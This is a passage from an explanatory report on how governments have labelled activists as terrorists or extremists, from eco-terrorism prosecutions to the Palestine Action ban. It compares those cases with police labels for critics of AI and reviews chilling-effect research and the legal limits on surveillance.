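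Lewis asked Congress for a wider law against attacks on animal businesses, and in November 2006 it passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act. The act covers people who deliberately damage the property of an animal business or a connected company, and people who use threats, vandalism or harassment to make someone connected with the business reasonably fear death or serious injury. It protects peaceful picketing, but it calls the crime "terrorism" even when nobody is hurt. Under the earlier, narrower law, prosecutors had already used that word for a man accused of releasing mink from farms.

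In 2009, US prosecutors used the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act of 2006 to charge four activists over protests at the homes of University of California researchers. A judge dismissed the indictment the next year because it did not specify what the four had done that was criminal. The act is still in force, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2017 in a case about activists who had released mink from a fur farm.

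In 2010 the Justice Department's Inspector General published a review of FBI investigations of five advocacy groups and one individual. The groups included Greenpeace USA, the animal rights group PETA, a pacifist Catholic organisation and a peace centre in Pittsburgh, according to The Washington Times (2010). The antiwar groups had nothing to do with eco-terrorism, so only part of the review is relevant to the use of that label.

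*FBI improperly investigated activists, Justice Department review finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) reports that some of the evidence for opening investigations was "factually weak" and that the FBI had put some members of the activist groups on terrorist watch lists. Georgetown Law also lists criticisms that agents kept some investigations open too long, retained information they should not have kept, and pursued matters that looked like state rather than federal crimes. The FBI's director, Robert Mueller, had also wrongly told Congress that agents expected to find terrorism suspects at a rally sponsored by a peace centre.

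The inspector general found no evidence that the FBI had chosen these groups because of their speech. Georgetown Law called this an exoneration, while the ACLU's *FBI Improperly Spied On Activists, Says Justice Department Inspector General* stressed that agents had treated non-violent civil disobedience as terrorism. Both are accurate. Agents with a broad idea of terrorism and a weak tip can harm a group's members without disliking the group's opinions.

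### Three labels that officials withdrew

In July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas, and ten days later another killed three in Baton Rouge. Both were Black men angry about police violence. In August 2017 the FBI's counterterrorism division wrote in an assessment of "Black Identity Extremists" that perceptions of police brutality had led to more planned attacks on officers and would probably lead to others. The assessment relied on six attacks since 2014, by men whose beliefs ranged from Black separatism to a version of "sovereign citizen" ideology, which denies the government's authority.

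The assessment leaked that October. Black members of Congress and civil rights groups objected that FBI analysts had invented a movement and defined it by a grievance that millions of peaceful people shared. The FBI replied that it does not investigate people for their opinions alone.

In December 2017, FBI agents in Dallas arrested Rakem Balogun, a Black activist whose Facebook posts they had been reading. Some of the posts praised the Dallas gunman, so the FBI had a reason to investigate him. But the only charge was illegal possession of a gun, and a judge dismissed it after Balogun had spent five months in jail.

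In 2019 the FBI told Congress that it no longer used the term "Black Identity Extremist". It had moved such cases into "racially motivated violent extremism", a category that also covers white supremacists. Several senators complained that merging the categories hid how much of the violence white supremacists committed.

In another case, analysts were right to pay attention early. In April 2009, Daryl Johnson's team at the Department of Homeland Security warned police that the recession and the election of a Black president could help right-wing extremists recruit. The team also expected extremists to seek out returning soldiers for their skills.

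Within about two months of the warning, an anti-abortion extremist murdered the doctor George Tiller, and a white supremacist killed a guard at the Holocaust museum in Washington. In 2012 a white supremacist who had served in the army killed six people at a Sikh temple in Wisconsin. The warning had identified a deadly threat, including extremists' interest in people with military training, though these attacks don't prove that the recession caused any violence, and the far right had killed people before 2009.

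Veterans' organisations and Republican politicians were furious. Some of their anger was justified, because a footnote said right-wing extremism could include groups devoted to a single issue, such as opposition to abortion or immigration. DHS withdrew the whole report within weeks, although it could have corrected the footnote and kept the warning. Johnson later said the department had dismantled his team.

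Extinction Rebellion, a climate group, blocked roads and bridges in London in April 2019, and police made more than 1,000 arrests. The disruption was illegal and expensive but not violent. Counter-terrorism police in south-east England then listed the group in a guide for teachers and other public employees, alongside a banned neo-Nazi organisation and a banned Islamist one. They soon withdrew the guide.

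In January 2020, *The Guardian* revealed that a British counterterrorism police guide had listed Extinction Rebellion as an extremist ideology. The guide advised readers to look out for young people who joined school walkouts or spoke in emotional terms about climate change and species extinction. The police recalled it within days, called the listing an error of judgement and said they did not consider the group extremist. The home secretary, Priti Patel, defended their decision to examine the group.

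The guide is probably the closest precedent for a police document that treats fear of AI as a warning sign. Many climate scientists are also alarmed about extinction, and a teenager's strong feelings about it are weak evidence of whether the teenager is dangerous.

### The ban on Palestine Action

Palestine Action is the hardest of these cases because its members committed serious crimes. The group, founded in Britain in 2020, mainly attacked sites belonging to the Israeli arms manufacturer Elbit Systems and to companies that did business with it. During a raid near Bristol in August 2024, an activist hit a police officer with a sledgehammer and fractured her spine. In June 2025, activists broke into an air force base and sprayed two military aircraft with paint.

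The government banned the group as a terrorist organisation that July. British law defines terrorism to include serious damage to property for a political cause, so an attack can qualify without endangering anyone. The offences created by a ban extend well beyond raids. They include expressing an opinion that supports the group while being reckless about whether this encourages others to support it, as the Divisional Court's *R (Huda Ammori) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) explains.

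Many people have broken that rule on purpose. By June 2026 police had arrested more than 3,300 people at protests, some for holding signs that said "I oppose genocide. I support Palestine Action." According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.K.'s ban on Palestine Action under terror legislation was lawful* (2026), prosecutors had charged more than 700, but the courts had paused the cases and convicted nobody. Defend Our Juries, which organises the protests, put the number of arrests at about 4,200 by early November.

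The Divisional Court ruled in February 2026 that the ban was unlawful, but left it in force while the government appealed. The judges rejected the group's claim to practise civil disobedience and accepted that it had committed acts of terrorism. But they found that these acts were very few, that ordinary criminal law could deal with them, and that the ban seriously interfered with free speech and peaceful assembly.

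In June the Court of Appeal's *Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) reversed this. The appeal judges agreed with the lower court about what kind of group Palestine Action was, and acknowledged that the ban would have a "chilling effect" on people afraid to express lawful views. They differed mainly in giving more weight to what the group might do next, because experts had told the home secretary that its attacks were becoming more serious, and in thinking that courts should defer more to ministers on national security.

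The case then went to the UK Supreme Court, which agreed to decide only whether the ban is compatible with the rights to free expression and assembly (*R (on the application of Ammori) (Appellant) v Secretary of State*). The court heard the appeal on 4 and 5 November, partly in closed session, and had not ruled by 3 December, according to The Times of Israel's *8 Palestine Action activists convicted over attack on UK defense company* (2026). The group's lawyer told the court that three of its 385 actions, fewer than 1%, met the legal definition of terrorism. That figure helps in judging how typical the terrorism was, but a few serious attacks are enough to give a government a reason to act.

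On 3 December a jury convicted eight activists of burglary and criminal damage, and six of them also of violent disorder, over a 2024 raid on an Elbit subsidiary. The government had cited the raid as one of three incidents of terrorism. The convictions support the Divisional Court's point that ordinary law can punish such raids. The government answers that punishing raiders afterwards did not stop the campaign, and the Court of Appeal could find no milder measure that would.

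In August 2026 the US Treasury also applied the terrorist label to Palestine Action, freezing any American assets it held and citing the British ban among its reasons. It also sanctioned an Italian group that provides websites and encrypted email to activists. US Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Violent Far-Left Terrorist Networks* (2026) relies on a 2001 order that defines terrorism to include acts dangerous to property or infrastructure, whereas the criminal statute requires danger to human life. JURIST's *US Treasury sanctions Palestine Action, two other groups over alleged terrorism ties* (2026) explains that these sanctions are legally separate from listing as a Foreign Terrorist Organization, although some newspapers say Palestine Action was listed as one.

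Americans who campaign lawfully against Elbit now share a cause with an organisation under terrorism sanctions, although the Treasury says it does not punish political speech. One such group's event appeared in a Virginia fusion centre's report.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Real danger | Who else the label reached | Main measures | What became of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer, 1954 | Soviet spying on the bomb programme | A government adviser who opposed a weapon | Loss of clearance, after wiretaps | Energy secretary vacated the decision in 2022 |
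| "Eco-terrorism", 2000s | Arson, sabotage and threats | People who released mink; protesters at researchers' homes | Investigations, prosecutions, a new law | The 2006 act remains in force |
| Right-wing extremism report, 2009 | Murders by far-right extremists | Opponents of abortion and immigration; veterans | A warning to police | DHS withdrew it within weeks |
| "Black Identity Extremists", 2017 | Murders of police officers | Critics of police violence | An assessment for police | FBI dropped the term by 2019 |
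| Extinction Rebellion, 2019–20 | Disruption, but no terrorism | Pupils and others worried about the climate | A guide for teachers and officials | Police recalled it within days |
| Palestine Action, from 2025 | Break-ins, serious damage, an injured officer | People holding signs | A ban, mass arrests, US sanctions | In force; Supreme Court ruling pending |

In every case, authorities treated people who had not been violent as security threats, but for different reasons. The FBI and DHS analysts defined their categories partly by opinions that many peaceful people hold. In Palestine Action's case, Parliament had already made it a crime to support a banned group, so the arrests of people holding signs are an intended result of the law, and better police training alone would not prevent them.

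Publicity quickly got rid of the informal labels. The police recalled a guide and the FBI stopped using a term out of embarrassment, without needing a court's permission. The formal decisions have lasted much longer, and the one against Oppenheimer stood for 68 years. Six cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that critics of AI have a better chance of removing "anti-tech violent extremism" while it is only a phrase in a police assessment. However, publicity works only on documents that become public, and officials may keep using an idea under another name.

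None of these cases is a good test of whether the terrorism label reduced violence. Attacks by the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) became much rarer after the FBI began arresting a group of ELF arsonists in December 2005, but prosecutors charged them mainly with arson and conspiracy. The Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act of 2006 came later and covers animal businesses, so it can't explain the drop in arson at housing developments, which is more likely due to ordinary detective work.

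Jewish organisations told the Supreme Court that the ban on Palestine Action had made Jewish institutions safer, according to Jewish News' *JLC and CST permitted to intervene in Palestine Action Supreme Court appeal*. They say activists had attacked Jewish charities and Jewish-owned businesses before the ban. But UA.News' *Palestine Action challenges ban in UK Supreme Court* reports that a new group, People Against Genocide, claimed to have smashed equipment at a defence company in Hertfordshire. One raid doesn't show that the ban failed, because there might have been more without it. A fair test would compare the number of raids by all such groups before and after July 2025.

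These cases are also famous because someone thought officials had made a mistake, so they can't show how often officials apply security labels too broadly. The 2009 report shows that officials can also abandon a warning too easily.

### How AI differs

The most important difference between these cases and AI is that the AI companies under attack share their critics' main worry. Fur farmers did not think the animal rights movement might be right, and Elbit does not agree with Palestine Action. But Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have warned of catastrophe, and the governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration, including the American one, acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". An analyst who treated fear of catastrophe as a sign of extremism would have to apply that test to these executives and officials too.

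This should make the label harder to defend, but it may not protect any particular person. All eight advisers at the 1949 meeting opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb, but only Oppenheimer faced a hearing over it. Officials already distrusted him, which made the same opinion look worse. An AI researcher with Chinese colleagues could be in a similar position today, especially if officials believe China directs the opposition to AI.

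People who fear an AI catastrophe have no organisation like the Earth Liberation Front or Palestine Action that claims attacks and encourages more. A ban like Britain's would therefore have no obvious target, but officials who wanted to act before an attack might rely more on what people believe. American law has no such ban for domestic groups, but a foreign group that sabotaged data centres could face the same sanctions as Palestine Action.

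The government had unusual power over Oppenheimer, because nobody could advise it on nuclear weapons without a clearance. Most people who study AI risk work for companies, universities and charities, and can publish without permission. Anyone who joined a secret programme like the one a congressional commission proposed in 2024 would lose that freedom. Officials could then remove a critic from the work by withdrawing a clearance, as they did with Oppenheimer in 1954.

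## What happens to open debate

Few critics of AI are likely to face a hearing like Oppenheimer's, but a threat label can lead people to say less even if no official ever contacts them. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, meaning that people hold back lawful speech or action because they fear surveillance or punishment. The limit to lawful conduct matters because debate loses nothing when a campaign group stops its members from threatening executives.

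### Who might say less, and who bears the cost

| What could change | Who bears the cost first | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and employees keep doubts to themselves | People who rely on their expertise | Staff surveys, anonymous letters, withdrawn papers |
| Funders avoid controversial groups | Small campaign groups | Refused grants, with the reasons |
| Non-citizens avoid protests and petitions | The non-citizens, and groups that need them | Testimony, changes in who signs |
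| Listeners reject a claim because of who else holds it | Anyone with a sound but unpopular argument | Officials who cite a critic's associates and ignore the argument |
| Governments and police receive fewer warnings | The public | Fewer reports from staff and campaigners |

An employee who thinks a new model is dangerous already risks losing their job by warning the public, while everyone would share any benefit. A little more fear may therefore be enough to keep them quiet, such as the fear that a future employer will associate a warning about extinction with the word "extremist".

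A foundation may stop funding a group over an accusation it doesn't believe, because it loses almost nothing by giving the money to a less controversial charity. The group may then have to close. In a 2025 memorandum on political violence, Trump told the tax authorities to look for charities that finance such violence, which gives foundations a reason to be cautious.

Commercial research on foreign influence could have a similar effect. Roth's *Whose AI?* (2026) describes a July report by Alethea, a digital risk company, which counted around 700 mentions of data centres by Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June, or about four a day across the three countries. Alethea distinguished "organic" from "coordinated" opposition, called a coordinated campaign "a target list not just a talking point", and offered to help companies tell the two apart. Roth worries that officials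 and companies will use such reports to discredit domestic critics. Cautious funders might avoid all groups critical of data centres because they can't easily check which ones are "organic".

Critics who are not citizens have more to lose than those who are. Klippenstein reported that the Justice Department addressed its September notice about foreign agents to "citizens and noncitizens". A foreign researcher whom prosecutors wrongly accuse may lose a visa before a court can correct the mistake. In September 2025, after a trial in Massachusetts, the federal judge William Young ruled that the government had unlawfully singled out foreign students and academics for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. Foreign professors had testified that they gave up travel, protest or writing out of fear.

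That case had nothing to do with AI, but American AI research depends heavily on people from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo found that slightly more of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China than in the United States.

People also discount claims because of who else makes them. In September 2026, the Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* attacked METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It objected that METR's chief executive had advocated open borders, and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. The chief executive's views on immigration don't affect whether METR's tests are accurate. But it is fair to examine METR's ties to government and to the companies whose models it tests, because most readers can't repeat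 the tests and must trust whoever ran them.

*Inside the Left's Anti-Data Center Movement*, published in the conservative magazine City Journal, makes a similar argument about data centres. It traces links between the campaigns against them and socialist groups, and mentions which rock musician one organiser married. It also says that the earliest opposition in Virginia came from local environmental groups and people who wanted to preserve historic sites. Voters may want to know who organises a campaign, but they can easily check a claim about electricity prices without knowing who made it.

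Governments depend on employees and outside testers to tell them when an AI system can do something dangerous, so if these people stay silent, officials could know less about the technology they want to protect. Police could also receive fewer warnings. Other critics of AI are the people most likely to hear remarks like Daniel Moreno-Gama's about killing chief executives, and they may hesitate to call the police if they think the police see them as suspects.

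Some evidence for this comes from another community. Tyler, Schulhofer and Huq (2010) surveyed 300 Muslim Americans in New York about counterterrorism policing. Those who thought the police made and applied their policies fairly were more willing to cooperate and report threats. But a survey can't show that seeing the police as fair made people more willing to cooperate, because people who already trust the police may also judge them more kindly.

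### What studies of surveillance have found

The best-known evidence of chilling effects concerns the period after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much internet traffic the agency collected. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) examined whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles about terrorism. He chose 48 articles that matched terrorism keywords the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and added up their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. In a separate survey, 415 internet users rated how sensitive the topics were.

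Average monthly views fell from 2,775,709 before the revelations to 2,249,095 afterwards. Penney gives the fall as about 19.5%, though his own averages work out at 19%. To separate a sudden fall from an existing trend, he fitted this model:

**views in month t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂A + β₃s + error**

Here *A* is 0 before the revelations and 1 afterwards, and *s* is the number of months since then. β₁ is the trend before June 2013, β₂ is the immediate change in views, and β₃ is the change in the trend. Leaving out the article on Hamas, Penney found that views had been rising by 41,421 a month, dropped immediately by 693,617, and then declined by 26,092 a month.

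The immediate fall varied with the set of pages:

| Wikipedia pages | Immediate fall in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| All 48 terrorism articles | 34% |
| The same, without "Hamas" | 24% |
| The 30 most sensitive articles | 26% |
| 23 articles on domestic security agencies and related topics | 19%, or 7% after a statistical correction |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

Since Wikipedia as a whole lost 15% of its traffic, Penney attributes only the remaining 10 or 11 percentage points to a chilling effect. The correction in the table accounts for how closely each month's traffic resembles the next month's, and it hardly changes the result for the 30 sensitive articles. It matters more for the security articles, which should not have frightened anyone, because their fall is not statistically significant after the correction. Penney calls their uncorrected fall insignificant too, but his appendix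 gives it a *p*-value of 0.010, which most researchers would call significant.

The claim of a lasting effect depends on excluding the Hamas article, which drew 1.2 million views in July 2014, during a war in Gaza, compared with about 72,000 in a typical month. With that article included, the long-term trend did not change significantly. Penney had good statistical reasons for removing it, but the spike also shows how strongly news affects what people read. An article republished by Strategic Study India (2016) suggests that the Snowden story may simply have distracted people from terrorism. Penney also had no true control group and couldn't tell whether readers went to other sites.

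Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, compared Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries before and after Edward Snowden's 2013 surveillance revelations. According to Vice, nearly 6,000 people rated the terms by whether a search might get them into trouble or embarrass them, and traffic for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 2.2 percentage points. Penney and the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, both report that a later version of the paper put the American fall at about 5%. In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker wrote that she had expected no effect, which makes wishful analysis a little less likely, although her co-author, Alex Marthews, ran a privacy campaign and had expected one.

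The statistics blog StatsChat (2014) pointed out that in the draft, searches in other categories fell by a similar amount, so fear of the government may not be the whole explanation. Silicon Republic adds that people may have moved the same searches to engines such as DuckDuckGo, which doesn't track its users. In that case, they would have changed their habits out of caution but still found the information.

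Elizabeth Stoycheff's 2016 experiment is closer to public debate because it examined people's willingness to speak. According to Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media*, she studied the "spiral of silence", in which people who think most others disagree with them are less likely to speak. Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports that 255 participants saw a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes against the Islamic State. Stoycheff reminded some of them that the government monitors online activity, then asked how willing they were to respond.

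The reminder did not silence everyone. People who supported surveillance, and to a lesser degree those who tolerated it, became more willing to speak when they thought they were in the majority and less willing when they thought they were in the minority. These two groups made up most of the sample. But 255 people is a small sample to divide by attitude, perceived support and whether they saw the reminder. Participants also only said what they would do. Stoycheff told Quartz that "a lot more work needs to be done".

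If her result applies to AI, surveillance would silence some critics more than others. Most Americans oppose data centres near their homes, so opponents can usually assume their neighbours agree. A worried engineer at a company racing to build advanced AI may feel outnumbered, and so be more likely to keep quiet.

None of the three studies appears to have been directly replicated in 2025 or 2026, though Penney argues in a 2025 book that surveillance encourages conformity as well as silence. The 10% figure is a poor estimate for AI critics, because the NSA revelations dominated the news for months and concerned nearly everyone who used the internet, whereas many people who worry about AI have probably never heard of the New York assessment. Any average effect is therefore likely to be smaller, though people who think the police already know their names could react much more strongly.

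### Why courts rarely hear these cases

An American who sues must show a concrete injury, a requirement called standing. In the late 1960s the US Army collected information about civilians' political activities, partly by sending agents to public meetings. Arlo Tatum, a pacifist, and others sued, arguing that the programme's existence discouraged lawful protest. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) the Supreme Court rejected the case by five votes to four. It held that a "subjective 'chill'" was no substitute for "specific present objective harm or a threat of specific future harm".

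The court applied the same rule in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), a challenge to NSA surveillance. The plaintiffs had spent money to keep their conversations private. The court found their fears too speculative and called their injuries "self-inflicted" because they had chosen to change their behaviour.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove, whom Penney quotes, points out that if courts believed everyone who claimed to have self-censored, anyone could sue. But if courts demand proof, most plaintiffs will fail, because nobody can observe what a person would otherwise have said. Neil Richards, another legal scholar, calls the result a "brutal paradox" because plaintiffs must prove that secret surveillance harmed them, but only the government knows whom it watched.

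Penney hoped his study would help, but a fall in average Wikipedia traffic doesn't show that surveillance harmed a particular plaintiff. Plaintiffs have done better with evidence of their own losses. In 1989 a federal appeals court let several Arizona churches sue over immigration agents' secret recordings of their services, because the churches said attendance had fallen and members had withdrawn. A campaign group challenging surveillance of AI's critics would need similar evidence, such as a list of members who left and why. The foreign academics' case in Massachusetts was easier to bring because officials had already arrested people for their speech.

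### What happened to the AI debate in 2026

There is no direct evidence so far that the label has silenced AI's critics. No published survey appears to have asked researchers, campaigners or funders whether it changed what they say, and no campaign group or laboratory employee seems to have publicly cancelled an event or withdrawn a statement because of it. Two sources describe the danger without naming anyone who has gone quiet. Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren't Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026) calls the label "a shortcut to silencing critics". Daniel Boguslaw, who broke the story for WIRED, told Hedges that the categories could cover anyone from a rowdy student to a pensioner at a council meeting.

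The missing evidence is hard to interpret, because people who keep quiet out of fear rarely say so. But we would also expect it if the label had little effect, so it should count at least a little against the worry.

Many critics have continued to speak in public. A photograph in Jacobin shows people in Imperial, California, at a nationwide protest against data centres on 18 July, almost eight weeks after WIRED's article. The same month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. On 23 September, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council and described AI as a possible risk to everyone, the Associated Press reported. They spoke even though Trump had posted a warning to "Traitors" about a conspiracy against AI nine days earlier, and the Justice Department had issued its notice a week earlier.

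But chief executives are a poor test of how free other people feel to speak. Altman and Amodei have lawyers, direct access to governments and companies that the administration wants to succeed. The employees who signed the letter were safer because they signed as a group, and a company can't easily dismiss a thousand engineers. They also signed in July, before Trump's harshest posts. Nobody knows how many of their colleagues wanted to sign but decided against it, or whether non-citizens signed less often.

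A local protester has none of these protections, and the Philadelphia police bulletin listed complaints about utility bills as a warning sign. But local protesters aren't always the most exposed. A well-paid foreign engineer has to worry about offending an employer and losing a visa, while a retired citizen at a council meeting has neither concern.

The clearest case of pressure on a lawful group came before the label was public. Five days after the firebombing, Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the two campaign groups were facing questions about it. PauseAI kept campaigning and repeated its warning about extinction in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says the two groups reflect "genuine public concern, not extremism".

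PauseAI's shortage of money doesn't show that funders were afraid. In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, someone asked how the group would tell volunteers that it had funding only until October. Nothing in the exchange connects the shortage to police or to the label, and small campaign groups often run out of money.

Critics of the authorities can also add to the fear. Books Behind Borders' *Opposed To AI Data Centers?* said opponents of data centres were now terrorists "according to the Federal Government". It relied on the Philadelphia bulletin, which isn't a federal document, and the passage it quoted doesn't call anyone a terrorist. Penney's study suggests why this exaggeration matters. The NSA had been collecting data for years, but Wikipedia traffic fell when the public heard about it. Journalists still have to publish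 such documents, but accurate reporting would frighten fewer people.

### Other reasons for silence

AI employees had reasons to keep quiet long before any police force wrote about them. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that they risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed. OpenAI then dropped those terms. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks, and six of them withheld their names. They feared retaliation by employers rather than being labelled terrorists.

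Companies can put pressure on outside critics as well. NBC News reported in October 2025 that, during OpenAI's legal dispute with Elon Musk, the company's lawyers had sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. Several of the groups called this an attempt to intimidate them. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics. Politicians later asked a similar question about China. A small group has to spend time and money on lawyers to answer such a question, whether or not the suspicion is correct.

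A researcher may also keep quiet out of loyalty, or because the evidence has changed their mind. To isolate the label's effect, a survey would have to ask about each cause separately and compare people who knew about the label with similar people who did not. An experiment like Stoycheff's could show an accurate summary of the New York assessment to some AI researchers, chosen at random, then ask all participants whether they would sign a public letter.

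### Whether repression makes violence more likely

Lubrano argues that ignoring, condemning or repressing lawful critics might increase their grievances and the risk of extremism. Treating their views as security threats, he writes, "only amplifies the narratives of the most radical factions". Abrams also opposes a response based purely on national security. Neither of them tests the argument, but it is plausible, because a person considering violence must first decide that lawful methods are useless, and police surveillance of council meetings would seem to confirm that.

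Some research on political conflict supports the view that repression can encourage violence. LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009) examined six British measures against political violence in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992. They found more evidence that the measures provoked attacks than that they deterred them. Only one, a large military operation in 1972, preceded a clear fall in the risk of new attacks. Moore (1998) found that dissidents in Peru and Sri Lanka tended to switch between peaceful protest and violence when the state repressed the method they were using.

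But even brutal and unjust force doesn't always backfire. Lyall (2009) compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled, often more or less at random, with similar villages it had not. Insurgent attacks from the shelled villages fell by 24% relative to the others. Christian Davenport's 2007 review of research on repression found that studies had linked it to more dissent, less dissent and no change.

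These studies mostly concern armed conflicts in which soldiers killed or imprisoned people. An entry in a police bulletin is far milder, and many of the people it describes will never know about it. Moore's result is the most useful for AI because it depends on which behaviour the authorities target, a choice even a small police department has to make.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer quoted in JBizNews' *Pause AI and Stop AI*, is among those who think apocalyptic warnings can radicalise "young, anxious followers". If she is right, a chilling effect might do good as well as harm.

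The effect of a threat label would depend on whom it silenced. It is most likely to deter people with jobs, visas and reputations to protect from speaking, and least likely to deter someone who is willing to go to prison. The remaining speakers would be angrier on average, and a frightened newcomer would meet fewer people who could explain why an attack is wrong and would not work. Peaceful campaigners also have a strong interest in making that case. *You can't trust violence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that a few acts of arson and tree-spiking were enough to create the word "ecoterrorist" and make environmentalists look more radical than they are.

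The label can't explain the attacks of April 2026, because the public first heard of it in late May. If surveillance of critics pushes people towards violence, later attackers should mention the surveillance in their writings or messages. Investigators could also check whether the attackers had tried lawful campaigning and given up on it.

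## Ways to separate violent threats from dissent

If a threat label mostly silences people who would never hurt anyone, police need a better way to decide whom to investigate. American law has several tests that separate violence from opinion, but most don't apply until a prosecutor wants a conviction or an officer wants to keep a file on someone. An analyst can write about a whole movement long before that.

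### When speech becomes a crime

The test for incitement comes from the Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had said at a filmed rally that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government went on suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence for political ends, and he faced up to ten years in prison.

The court reversed the conviction. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating force only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The judges also distinguished teaching that violence is morally necessary from preparing a group for violence and "steeling it to such action".

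Someone who publishes an essay arguing that it is right to kill AI executives is probably not guilty of incitement, because nobody is about to act on it. A warning that AI may cause human extinction is even further from incitement, since it doesn't advocate a crime.

Threats against particular people get less protection. The Supreme Court case *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) involved a man who had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening a new account each time she blocked him. Some messages implied that he was watching her, and one told her to die. She stopped walking alone and cancelled some of her performances.

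A "true threat" is a serious statement that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence, which excludes jokes and obvious exaggeration. In Counterman v. Colorado (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must also prove recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously ignored a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening violence. Colorado hadn't had to prove this, so the court threw out the judgment against Counterman. Incitement requires proof of intent, a stricter standard, because it is often very close to political protest. The court accepted that even the recklessness rule would let some dangerous people escape conviction.

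Both tests work well for separating crime from opinion in court, and neither depends on anyone's views on AI. But they limit only whom the state can punish, so police can still read, record and circulate much speech that could not be prosecuted.

### When police may keep a file

A federal regulation, 28 CFR Part 23, applies at an earlier stage. It allows a criminal intelligence system to hold information about a person only if there is reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in crime. This means an officer must have enough facts to believe there is a "reasonable possibility" that the person is involved in a definable criminal activity. The text is in *28 CFR Part 23 Regulation*, published by NCIRC, a resource centre for police intelligence.

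The regulation also bars files on anyone's political, religious or social views unless the information directly relates to a crime and the subject is a suspect. Officials must review each entry within five years and destroy anything misleading or obsolete.

This is the most useful of the legal tests for AI's critics, because it explicitly covers political opinions and applies even without a prosecution. But according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *A Guide to Criminal Intelligence Policies* (2015), the test covers only systems that several jurisdictions share and that receive funding under a particular crime-control law. The attorney general can also waive parts of it.

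A person can appear in one of these files without being a suspect. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Criminal Intelligence Sharing Systems; Policy Clarification* (1999) allows officers to enter people and organisations that don't meet the standard but are relevant to a suspect's criminal activity. The organiser of a chat server where a suspect planned an attack could therefore appear in the suspect's file.

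### The FBI's limits

The FBI's own rules grew out of scandal. Defending Rights & Dissent's *Can the FBI Spy on the First Amendment?* (2026) recounts that by the early 1970s the bureau had spent decades watching Americans' political activities, including those of Martin Luther King Jr. and the movement against the Vietnam War. In response, Attorney General Edward Levi prohibited investigations of speech that didn't advocate violence in 1976, according to EPIC's *The Attorney General's Guidelines*.

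The 2008 version, the Justice Department's *The Attorney General's Guidelines for Domestic FBI Operations*, is looser. It does not authorise agents to investigate Americans "solely for the purpose of monitoring" activities that the First Amendment protects. Because of the word "solely", agents can still monitor these activities if they have another purpose. An agent who wants to prevent attacks on data centres, for example, can read a critic's public posts.

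The methods agents may use depend on the evidence they already have. To open an *assessment*, they need an authorised purpose but no facts suggesting wrongdoing. They can then search public websites, interview people, use informants and watch someone in public. A *preliminary investigation* requires some information indicating a possible crime or security threat, and a *full investigation* requires more substantial facts. Agents must choose the least intrusive feasible method, but nobody can sue to enforce the guidelines.

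Some evidence suggests that officials have ignored even the "solely" rule. On 5 October 2026, lawyers for Jill Fields, a former FBI intelligence supervisor in Los Angeles, sent the Senate the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Jill Fields* (2026). She alleges that in 2025 senior officials ordered investigations of people solely for lawfully protesting against immigration raids, and that she suffered reprisals for objecting. No court has tested her account. If it is true, the rule did not prevent the order, though it gave her a clear standard to cite.

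The FBI may also have weakened its internal safeguards. Racket News' *While Congress Ponders Cutting Spy Powers, the FBI Amps Up Domestic Surveillance* reports that the bureau deleted a large part of its rulebook. The report relies on unnamed FBI sources, so it is uncertain which protections, if any, were removed.

### Why bulletins escape these tests

In October 2003 the FBI sent police a bulletin about protests against the occupation of Iraq. Its list of protest tactics included banners, sit-ins and online fundraising as well as homemade bombs. The Justice Department's inspector general asked whether the bulletin violated the First Amendment. *Constitutionality of Certain FBI Intelligence Bulletins* (2004), by the department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that it did not.

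The lawyers reasoned that the bulletin didn't restrict anyone's speech and asked police to report only potentially illegal acts. They also doubted that monitoring and reporting lawful protest, "without more", would raise a substantial constitutional problem. This is a reasonable answer to a narrow legal question, since a warning to police is not a punishment. But the lawyers considered only the bulletin's text, not how police used it, and even a lawful bulletin can lead an officer to treat a banner as suspicious.

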